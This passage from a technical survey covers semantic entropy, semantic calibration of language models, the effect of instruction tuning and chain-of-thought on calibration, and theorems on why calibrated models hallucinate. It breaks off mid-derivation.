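Two-way entailment is a strict test, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where it failed. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program formed two groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, while entropy over strings classified it correctly.

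Simple rules fix some of these cases. Lamb and colleagues convert dates to a standard format and number words to digits, since entailment models often put "20" and "twenty" in different groups. If the reference answer gives only a year, they accept any date within it, though this rule can't help in ordinary use, where there is no reference answer. They checked 100 questions and found that 94% of the groupings were correct. Most errors came from different ways of saying that the model didn't know.

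Another approach replaces entailment with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui show in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) that entailment separates two near-identical statements about mitochondria because only one mentions the body. The cosine similarity of the statements' embeddings is 0.974, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. They therefore average the similarity between all pairs of answers instead of grouping the answers by meaning. This method matched or beat semantic entropy for three models on three question sets. On one set, with each method at its best threshold, it classified 78% of Llama's correct answers as reliable, compared with 65% for semantic entropy, but it also accepted 26% of the wrong ones, compared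 with 17%.

Embeddings can also rate contradictory answers as similar. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) changed only the key fact in correct answers, for example replacing Paris with Madrid. A standard embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Entailment models had the opposite problem, giving pairs of correct answers an average score of only 0.29 when one was much longer than the other.

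Hoche and colleagues concluded that the comparison should test whether two answers state the same fact in reply to the question. They trained an encoder to do this on answers sampled from one Llama model and marked right or wrong by a second model. Training moved the encoder's representations of right answers closer together, and those of right and wrong answers to the same question further apart. They then used the encoder to group answers from six other models, three of which answered questions about images. Over 18 combinations of model and question set, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726.

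The gain may be partly due to a weak baseline. On TriviaQA, entailment-based semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.577 in their tests, whereas Kuhn and colleagues had reported 0.83 on the same dataset with an older model. But the encoder also improved most of the other methods they tried, and it made comparing the answers about 30 times faster.

In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) keep explicit groups of answers but form them from embeddings. Each group has one actual answer at its centre so that a person can inspect it. Their AUROCs are competitive with those of entailment-based grouping, but they tune the grouping separately for each model and question set, which requires answers already marked as right or wrong.

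These repairs are mostly meant to improve ranking. Hoche and colleagues also report ECE, but only after fitting a function that turns each method's scores into probabilities, so their ECE doesn't show whether the group shares are calibrated. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) addresses calibration more directly for methods without discrete groups. These methods use the eigenvalues of a matrix to summarise how widely the answers' embeddings are spread. Gruber and colleagues apply temperature scaling to the eigenvalues and prove that minimising a proper score then gives the best calibration this scaling can achieve. In their experiments, current models were systematically overconfident.

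### Too few samples

Ten samples often miss the less likely meanings. In the Australian example, Melbourne has a probability of 0.10, so the chance that it never appears in ten samples is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the samples split six to four between Canberra and Sydney, the count-based entropy is 0.67 nats instead of the true 0.93. The estimate averages 0.81 nats over all possible sets of ten samples.

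In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They treated the probability-weighted entropy from 100 samples as the true value and found that count-based estimates from typical sample sizes were too low on average. Probability-weighted estimates were also too low, so access to token probabilities doesn't remove the bias.

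Their correction starts by estimating the semantic alphabet size, which is the number of different meanings the model could produce. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and they rely on the number of species seen exactly once. If n samples contain k meanings, and f of those meanings appear only once, the estimated total is

k × n / (n − f).

Six samples of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne give 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. The formula divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning. It also adds nothing to the observed count when no meaning appears exactly once, as in the six-to-four split above, even though Melbourne is missing. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They then scale down the observed shares to leave some probability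 for unseen meanings.

With ten samples, the corrected entropy was closer to the 100-sample value than the uncorrected entropy was, for all five models on all four question sets. The correction removed only part of the error. For Llama 3.1 on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.68 to 0.80, which reduced the typical error from about 1.3 nats to 0.9. The estimated number of meanings, used by itself, detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

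Semantic confidence estimated from a small number of samples is biased towards overconfidence. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings. Its true semantic confidence is 0.50, but the larger group in ten samples cannot have a share below 0.50, and its average share is 0.62. This bias may help explain a result from Lamb and colleagues, who varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for Llama on Natural Questions. Calibration improved with more samples and began to level off after about ten, while AUROC hardly changed.

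### Errors the model repeats

Sampling measures how much a model's answers vary, which is only indirect evidence of whether they are right. Some questions have many right answers. McCabe and colleagues built a small test set in which one question has 722 acceptable answers that differ in meaning. A model that gave a different right answer each time would have high semantic entropy and low semantic confidence, even though all its answers were right.

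The opposite case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, is more dangerous. Its semantic entropy is then zero and its semantic confidence is 1. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such errors, which can come from common misconceptions in the training data or from systematic failures of reasoning. Better grouping and more samples don't help, because the answers agree.

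Recalibration can correct for these errors on average but can't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 100 questions and 10 of them are wrong. Reporting a confidence of 0.9 instead of 1 would make the model calibrated on those questions, but all 100 answers would still have the same score. Sampling at a higher temperature might produce some disagreement, but only if the model gives the alternatives enough probability.

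Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors are a major category because semantic entropy outperformed their trained classifier, which could in principle learn to spot any kind of error, including consistent ones. This evidence is indirect, since AUROC doesn't measure how many errors were of each kind, and the classifier may have been weak. The classifier needed questions with known answers for training, and its performance dropped when the test questions came from a different set.

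## Why training on tokens can produce calibration over meanings

Pretraining optimizes only next-token prediction, yet base models are often well calibrated over the meanings of short answers. One explanation is that a model imitating human text closely enough must also reproduce how often people express each meaning. Real models probably don't imitate it closely enough to guarantee calibration over the meanings of long answers. Nakkiran and colleagues have a better explanation, which applies when a model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. Their experiments on base models largely support it.

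### Imitating text closely enough

If a model gave each string the probability it has under the text distribution D, it would also give each meaning its probability under D, because the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the strings that express it. Its semantic confidence would then equal the chance that a human-written answer has the most likely meaning. If the reference answers also came from D, the model would be semantically calibrated.

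A model that only approximates D diverges from it, and the divergence has two parts:

KL over strings = KL over meanings + average KL over wordings of the same meaning.

Neither part can be negative, so grouping strings by meaning never increases the divergence. The table compares the model's probabilities in the Australian example with invented frequencies for human text.

| Answer | Model | Human text |
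|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The divergence over strings is 0.102 nats. Over meanings it is 0.006 nats, because the model gives Canberra a total of 0.55 and people give it 0.60. The other 0.096 nats come from how the model phrases "Canberra".

Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence into a limit on the error of any single probability. For any event A,

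|M(A) − D(A)| ≤ √(KL(D ‖ M) / 2).

Applying this to the most likely meaning and averaging over questions shows that the semantic calibration error is at most √(d/2), where d is the model's average excess loss per answer in nats. If d is 0.02, the error is at most 0.1. If d is 2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because calibration error can't exceed 1. A 200-token answer reaches d = 2 with an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token, so the argument is useful for answers of a few words but not for long ones.

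*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result that doesn't require the total excess loss to be small. It applies to tests that read the next k tokens and return yes or no, such as a check that a piece of algebra is valid. Suppose a test returns yes more often for the model's text than for human text, by a margin of α. Reducing the probability of the texts that pass would then lower the model's loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. If the loss can't be lowered that much in this way, the test can't distinguish the two kinds of text by that margin, however much the model differs from D in other ways.

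They use this to show that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent network gives a model whose output no test of limited size can tell apart from its training text. Recurrent networks are an older design than the one behind most current language models. The network in the proof also makes its corrections by summing over every possible continuation of k tokens, and the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k, so a practical model would need a shortcut.

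### Calibration as the absence of an easy correction

Nakkiran and colleagues apply similar reasoning to confidence. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 0.7, its most likely meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss on these questions by making every string with that meaning less probable.

The gain follows from the same rescaling that Kalai and colleagues applied to whole texts. Let v be the semantic confidence and a the fraction of these questions on which the reference answer has the most likely meaning. Multiplying the probability of every string with that meaning by e^t and rescaling changes the expected log loss by

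−a·t + log(1 − v + v·e^t).

As before, the slope at the starting point is the miscalibration, here v − a. With v = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor e^t is about 0.64. It lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per answer.

The theory covers any way of grouping answers, not only by meaning. A collapsing function B takes a question and an answer and returns a class, such as the answer's meaning, the letter of a multiple-choice option or the language of the answer. A model is B-confidence-calibrated if, among questions where its most likely class has probability v, the reference answer falls in that class a fraction v of the time. Semantic calibration is the case where B returns the answer's meaning.

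Nakkiran and colleagues extend Błasiok and colleagues' equivalence from yes-or-no outcomes to classes of answers. They show that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no correction of the kind above would lower its expected loss. A correction can use a different factor at each level of confidence, so the proof sets t = τ(v), where τ is any function that assigns each confidence a number between −1 and 1. The loss is convex in the size of the correction, so a correction can't lower it if the slope in its direction is zero. That slope is the average of τ(v) × (v − a) over questions, and it is zero for every choice of τ only if a = v at every level of confidence.

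They also prove an approximate version. Let e be the calibration error and g the largest saving per answer from such corrections, now with factors between e⁻⁴ and e⁴ (where e is the base of natural logarithms). For log loss, the result implies

2e² ≤ g ≤ 4e.

The calibration error is therefore at most √(g/2). This has the same form as the bound from Pinsker's inequality, but g is only the loss that the model could remove by adjusting its confidence. A model might be 2 nats per answer from D because it lacks facts or chooses unusual words, and still be calibrated if adjusting its confidence would not remove any of those 2 nats.

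The argument then relies on Błasiok and colleagues' assumption that training has already made every correction that is easy to learn. A later theorem by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu, Kalai and Nakkiran (2024) partly supports this assumption. If a small network can represent a set of corrections, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them.

The assumption is plausible but not trivial, because correcting miscalibration reduces the loss only slightly. The reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the error, so correcting an error of two percentage points in the example would lower the loss by only about 0.001 nats per answer. Training also has to stop at the right time. Nakkiran and colleagues note that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy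 improves. They think this explains why image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident.

The theory covers only the probability of the most likely class. Calibrating the whole distribution over classes would require a separate correction for every possible distribution, and there are far too many of these to learn. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect semantic entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the classes, to match the uncertainty in human answers.

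### Predicting the answer before writing it

The corrections apply to whole answers, but a language model can change only the probability of its next token. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what the change would have to be. For each possible next token, let g now stand for the probability that the finished answer will have the most likely meaning if the model writes that token. The corrected probability is proportional to

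original probability × [1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) × g].

Suppose the model in the Australian example should lower its confidence in Canberra from 0.55 to 0.45. To do this, it multiplies the probability of Canberra answers by 0.67, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The first token "Canberra" has g = 1, so its factor is 0.67, while "Sydney" has g = 0 and a factor of 1. If "It's" led to Canberra only 80% of the time, its factor would be 0.74.

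This formula provides the shortcut that Cao and Vempala's construction lacks. The model needs only v and g, rather than a sum over every continuation. Both are predictions about the model's own answer, so computing them requires estimating which answers it is likely to give, but not which answer is right. Given v and g, a small circuit of fixed depth can make the correction.

The hardest prediction is probably the one before the first token, when the model has only the question. For "What is the capital of France?", a model can plausibly predict immediately that its answer will be Paris, whatever the wording. For a problem with many steps, it may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through them. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use a simpler condition in practice, expecting a base model to be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict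 its own distribution over meanings from the question alone.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own distribution over meanings, the corrections are easy to learn | They prove that a small circuit can represent the corrections, but not that training would find them |
| A base model has already made every easy correction | An assumption, with a theorem about a similar case |
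| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, along with the converse |

Separate evidence suggests that models hold some of this information before they start to answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes small classifiers that take as input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These classifiers could predict whether the model's semantic entropy would be high or low from the states at the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything.

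But log loss can also reward abilities that a model doesn't have. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A person can write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that generates text from left to right gets the product first and must factor it, which computer scientists believe is infeasible when the two primes are large enough.

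### Tests on base and instruction-tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of questions:

- TriviaQA, the trivia questions from earlier studies of semantic entropy
- SimpleQA, factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o
- GSM8K, grade-school word problems in arithmetic
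- OpenMathInstruct-2, mainly competition-level mathematics problems

The experiments used up to 10,000 questions from each set and sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Every prompt included five solved examples to show the model how to answer. In one style, the model answered with a word, phrase or number. In another, it answered with a full sentence, and the examples deliberately varied in structure so that the same answer would appear in many wordings. A third style, used only for mathematics, was chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

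To group the answers, they first extracted the final answer from each response. They used a program for short and chain-of-thought responses in mathematics, and another language model, Qwen3-14B, for the rest. For the trivia and factual questions, Qwen3-14B also judged which answers agreed. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

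Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a sentence. The similar results for the two styles fit the theory, since the wording shouldn't matter if the model can predict the meaning. The table shows the results on the competition problems for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Style of answer | Calibration error of base models | Calibration error of instruction-tuned versions |
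|---|---|---|
| Short answer or full sentence | 0.02–0.03 | 0.94–0.95 (short), 0.49–0.51 (sentence) |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.20–0.23 | 0.10–0.15 |

An error of 0.95 is possible only if a model gives almost the same answer in every sample and almost all its answers are marked wrong. Formatting problems may therefore explain part of this error. With chain-of-thought, the instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the base models.

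Size made no clear difference to calibration in base models that answered directly. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration error was also unrelated to accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't disclose training details. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary enough on questions it tends to get wrong. But in the earlier tests by Kadavath and colleagues, larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

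Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train a model on something other than log loss, though it doesn't imply that the model must be overconfident. To separate the effect of the loss from that of instruction tuning in general, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. One was the base model, and another had supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss on example responses. The third had supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people or another model preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

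This comparison suggests that the training objective matters more than the chat format, but it covers only one family of models, and the DPO training also used different data. DPO is also not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in their November 2025 preprint, but referred more broadly to instruction-tuning procedures in the version they presented at ICLR 2026.

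*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar gap on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. For six pairs of open models, the ECE of the option probabilities was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base versions and 0.11 to 0.42 for the instruction-tuned versions in their normal chat format. On average, instruction tuning added 0.13 to the ECE and the chat format added only another 0.03. These results are for single letters, not sampled meanings, but a collapsing function could also return a letter as a class.

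A model can be able to predict its own answer and still be poorly calibrated. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models settle on one topic before their first output token, even when the prompt leaves the choice open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The test used only eight pairs of prompts, which had no right or wrong answers. If the same happens with factual questions, a model's answer would be easy to predict and its semantic confidence would be close to 1, whether or not the answer was right.

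### Testing the condition directly

The theory would explain little if researchers could decide only afterwards which answers a model had been able to predict, so Nakkiran and colleagues measured this ability separately. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Given a GSM8K question, the adapted model learned to output the final answers from the original model's 50 samples, without any reasoning or extra wording.

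They then tested the adapted model on 2,000 new questions. Its score was the KL divergence between the original model's distribution over answers and the adapted model's predictions:

KL gap = log loss of the adapted model − semantic entropy of the original model.

A gap of zero would mean that the original model's distribution over answers was perfectly predictable from the question. The test doesn't use the correct answers, so it can predict calibration on questions that nobody has marked.

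The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answer styles. Where the gap was small, the original model was well calibrated. The chain-of-thought cases had large gaps and large calibration errors, as did the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

The result supports the theory, but it covers only 15 cases, all from one model family and one question set. Much of the correlation comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers, which also differ in other ways. The small model is stronger evidence, because it was an exception among the direct answers and the probe identified it. The theory also doesn't specify how small the gap must be, so it can't yet predict the size of a model's calibration error.

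### Why reasoning makes base models underconfident

Base models became underconfident at mathematics when they used chain-of-thought, which usually makes models more accurate. This is because semantic confidence is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, whereas semantic accuracy depends only on whether that answer is right.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model makes a mistake in 3% of steps. About 74% of its solutions (0.97¹⁰) reach the right answer, and the rest reach various wrong answers. With 50 samples, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. Over many such problems, the model would have a semantic confidence of 0.74 and a semantic accuracy close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead.

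If human solutions contain no mistakes, a 3% chance of a mistake at each step adds only about 0.03 nats of loss per step, or 0.3 nats over the whole solution, but it produces a calibration error of 0.26. Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the error is at most 0.39 here. This guarantee is weak partly because a small loss can produce a large error, not just because the proof is pessimistic.

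Giving the right answer a larger share of the probability would reduce the training loss. But to make that correction, the model would have to predict its most likely final answer before it began to reason, and then judge whether each new token led away from it. If it could do that reliably, it would have little need to write out the reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought helps because it gives the model more computation than it has before the first token. Their argument for calibration fails in this case for the same reason.

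The same base models were well calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration. Answering immediately made them less accurate, but also less confident. The theory doesn't predict in general whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems.

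### Conflicting results on reasoning models

Most follow-up work from 2026 concerns instruction-tuned and reasoning models, for which the theory doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) still found that agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated in such models, even after long reasoning. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning models' responses averaged about 4,200 tokens. The other three methods they tested, including P(True) and asking the model for its confidence, were poorly calibrated.

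The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that chain-of-thought disrupts calibration. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this experiment because those models followed the long-form tasks poorly. They also scored each response by the share of the other nine samples that agreed with it, instead of scoring only the most common answer. In the ten-step example, right responses would score about 0.74 and wrong ones close to 0, which would reduce the calibration error from 0.26 to about 0.19.

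For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is a different task from producing one answer to an open question. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model could be right 75% of the time by rejecting every option.

One of their main summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient, because a model whose accuracy was always half its confidence would get a perfect score. They also report ECE and calibration plots, which do not have this weakness.

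*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. In all twelve combinations of models and test conditions, agreement between samples was positively correlated with whether the majority answer was right, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. This correlation reflects ranking more than calibration, which the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA show more directly. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong at most 20% of the time.

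*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that answers with more agreement were more often right in 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, but it warns that agreement "is not a correctness probability". For cases with no correct answers to train on, it uses agreement as the training signal for a confidence score that takes less compute.

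Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four sets of questions and that parts of their theory lack formal definitions. They also expect miscalibration on questions that are unlike the training data or built around common misconceptions. Their method takes a lot of computation because it samples many answers to each question, and they did not try to make it practical.

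## Matching what people write versus matching what is true

Log loss rewards a model for matching the answers people write, whether or not those answers are true. A model that is perfectly calibrated to text can therefore be badly calibrated to truth, and the gap depends on how often people are right. Even if people never wrote anything false, a model calibrated to their text would generate some false statements, because it would have to guess at facts it had not seen.

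### One confidence, two outcomes

Suppose people have written many answers to each of 100 questions, and on every question 70% of the answers agree. A model reproduces these shares exactly, so its semantic confidence is always 0.70. If someone draws one written answer per question at random, the model's most likely answer will match about 70 of the 100 draws. The model is calibrated to text by construction, but its most likely answer could be correct on any number of the 100 questions.

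| | Common answer right on 95 questions | Common answer right on 20 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expected match with a randomly drawn written answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Match with the correct answer | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Calibration to truth | Underconfident by 0.25 | Overconfident by 0.50 |
| Log loss on written answers at a confidence of 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Log loss on written answers at the confidence that matches truth | 0.93 | 1.19 |

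The last two rows count only whether a written answer is the common one. In the second case, a model that lowered its confidence to 0.20 would be calibrated to truth. But its log loss on text would almost double, so pretraining would push its confidence back up to 0.70.

The same distinction applies to confidence stated in words. A base model that writes "I'm 90% sure" as often as people do in similar contexts has matched how they talk, and its stated 90% is only as reliable as theirs.

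### When the two outcomes coincide

A model that matches text gives an answer probability q when a share q of written answers agree on it. The model is also calibrated to truth if, across all such questions, the common answer is right a fraction q of the time. This could happen by luck, if errors in opposite directions cancel. It is guaranteed if every question has one correct answer and people always write it, because every written answer is then correct.

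When writers all agree on the correct answer, any uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. Suppose a model has to name the capitals of obscure provinces, and knows only that the capital is the largest city in 70% of them. It gives the largest city in each province a probability of 0.70. Every reference book gives the right capital, so this confidence is calibrated to both text and truth.

Trivia benchmarks come close to this situation. Quiz writers usually check their answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, so the relevant text is whatever tends to follow correctly answered quiz questions, not everything on the web. Their theory also requires a model to have made the easy corrections on each set of test questions separately. They consider this plausible if the set resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. They say TruthfulQA, a benchmark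 of common misconceptions, fails this condition.

Some questions have no single correct answer. If 40% of people asked to name a fruit write "apple", a model that gives "apple" a probability of 0.40 is calibrated to text. In a test of correctness, 0.40 would look far too low, because every fruit is a correct answer. The probability describes how often people write "apple" rather than the model's confidence that the answer is correct.

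Matters of taste cause the opposite problem. *DISCO* (2025) describes a TruthfulQA question about which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often name Gillette, probably because of its advertising slogans, but the benchmark's preferred answer is that no answer is objectively correct. A high probability for "Gillette" may therefore be a good forecast of text, even though no fact could make that answer correct.

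### Questions that people get wrong

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

TruthfulQA defines an imitative falsehood as a false statement that has a high probability under the training distribution. It contrasts this with an ordinary failure to learn, such as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model with a lower log loss should be better at multiplication but produce more imitative falsehoods.

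The results fitted this prediction. The researchers judged an answer truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" counted as truthful. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family, though more informative.

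Two checks suggest that the misconceptions, rather than confusing phrasing, caused most of the errors. Confusing phrasing was a concern because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. In the first check, they changed one to three words in each question to make it an ordinary trivia or common-sense question of the same form, and larger models answered these controls more truthfully than smaller ones. In the second, they reworded the original questions, which made little difference. The researchers could not rule out other weaknesses related to meaning.

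The filtering also means that the 58% figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-3 was truthful in general. Choosing questions because a model fails on them can make even a calibrated model look overconfident, just as a good weather forecaster would look bad if we counted only the forecasts that went wrong. But hard questions don't always make models look overconfident, since base models were well calibrated on the ones in SimpleQA. One likely reason is that models are less confident when asked about obscure facts than when repeating popular misconceptions.

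### Whether newer models repeat misconceptions

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators reported in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models now often scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance. They also found that scores seemed to improve with size among recent base models, but were unsure whether this held when models wrote their own answers without examples.

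Post-training still seems to matter a great deal. Base models scored substantially lower than chat models with similar results on general tests of ability. One would expect this if pretraining teaches a model both facts and misconceptions, and post-training teaches it which to give as an answer.

A base model's preference for truth can also be unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate training checkpoints from two model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model then had to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions. A model that had learned to label claims by how true they sound would do badly.

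Performance rose and fell repeatedly between checkpoints, although training loss and standard benchmark results looked stable. On a related arithmetic test, where the example answers happened to form the sequence 1, 2, 3, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% at one checkpoint, 0% after 20 billion more tokens of training, and 82% after another 20 billion. Larger models followed superficial patterns less often overall, but they showed the same swings on harder tasks. Models with almost the same log loss can therefore differ in whether they label claims by truth or by plausibility.

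TruthfulQA scores need some caution because the answers contain clues to which ones are true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The creators responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer. But *Judging by the cover* (2026) reports that a classifier that sees only six features of the answers' style, and not the questions, gets 68.9% on the new version, where chance is 50%. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones.

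Language models don't necessarily rely on these clues. Nearly all the models in the creators' tests did better with two options than with several, although the extra options should have helped any model that was looking for the odd one out. Fourteen open models also rank in nearly the same order on the full set as on a cleaned set of 476 pairs that lacks most of the stylistic clues. The comparisons between models are probably sound, but all these figures measure accuracy, not whether a model is right to give a misconception a probability of 0.30.

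### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that even a model trained only on true statements must generate false ones at a certain rate if it is calibrated to text. Their example is a sentence about someone having a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. "Sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions after "tuna", but a model that makes up complete sentences of this kind will nearly always be wrong.

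"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration in terms of "factoids", pieces of information that may be true or false and count as the same however they are worded. A model is calibrated if, for each probability z, the factoids it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in naturally occurring text. The definition doesn't depend on whether the factoids are true.

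The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts in the training data. It assumes that each document contains at most one factoid, that false factoids greatly outnumber true ones, and that after training every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true. With probability at least 1 − η over the choice of world and training data,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/η − √(6 ln(6/η) / n).

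The terms are as follows:

- The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false factoid.
- The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents, n.
- Miscalibration is the distance between the model's distribution over factoids and a calibrated one. It lies between 0 and 1.
- The ratio of true to false factoids is at most r, which is tiny for most arbitrary facts.

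For 99% certainty, the last two terms are 300r and about 6.2/√n, so both are small for a large training set.

The monofact rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If one document is removed at random from the training data, its fact is new to the remaining documents only if it appears nowhere else, so the share of facts seen once estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. If that share is 20%, about 20% of new documents will state facts absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to reserve probability for these facts, but it can't distinguish them from the much more numerous falsehoods that look like them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

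A model could avoid these errors by repeating only facts from its training data. It would then give no probability to the 20% of new text that contains unseen facts, so its miscalibration would be about 0.20 and the bound would fall to zero.

The theorem's predictions depend on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of what it generates about lunches. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

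### Questions, birthdays and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. They first observe that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because any language model can be used to classify statements as valid when it assigns them a probability above a threshold.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. As before, A is the group of statements above the threshold, and δ is the gap between M(A) and D(A). Test the classifier on an equal mixture of human text, which they assume is all valid, and errors drawn uniformly from E. If its error rate is ε, then

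2ε = [1 − D(A)] + |A ∩ E| / |E|.

The first term is the share of valid text that the classifier rejects, and the second is the share of errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the second term is at most M(A ∩ E). The first term is at most 1 − M(A) + δ. Of the probability 1 − M(A) that the model gives to rejected statements, at most |V|/|E| can belong to valid ones, because each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. Everything else belongs to errors. Adding these limits and rearranging gives

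M(E) ≥ 2ε − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here M(E) is the probability that the model generates an error. If the training data contain no information about whether a statement is valid, the classifier can only guess, so ε is close to 1/2 and M(E) is close to 1.

For arbitrary facts, the bound again depends on facts seen once. Suppose that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random independently of the others, and that human text gives either this answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question receives a real answer exactly once. With at least 99% probability,

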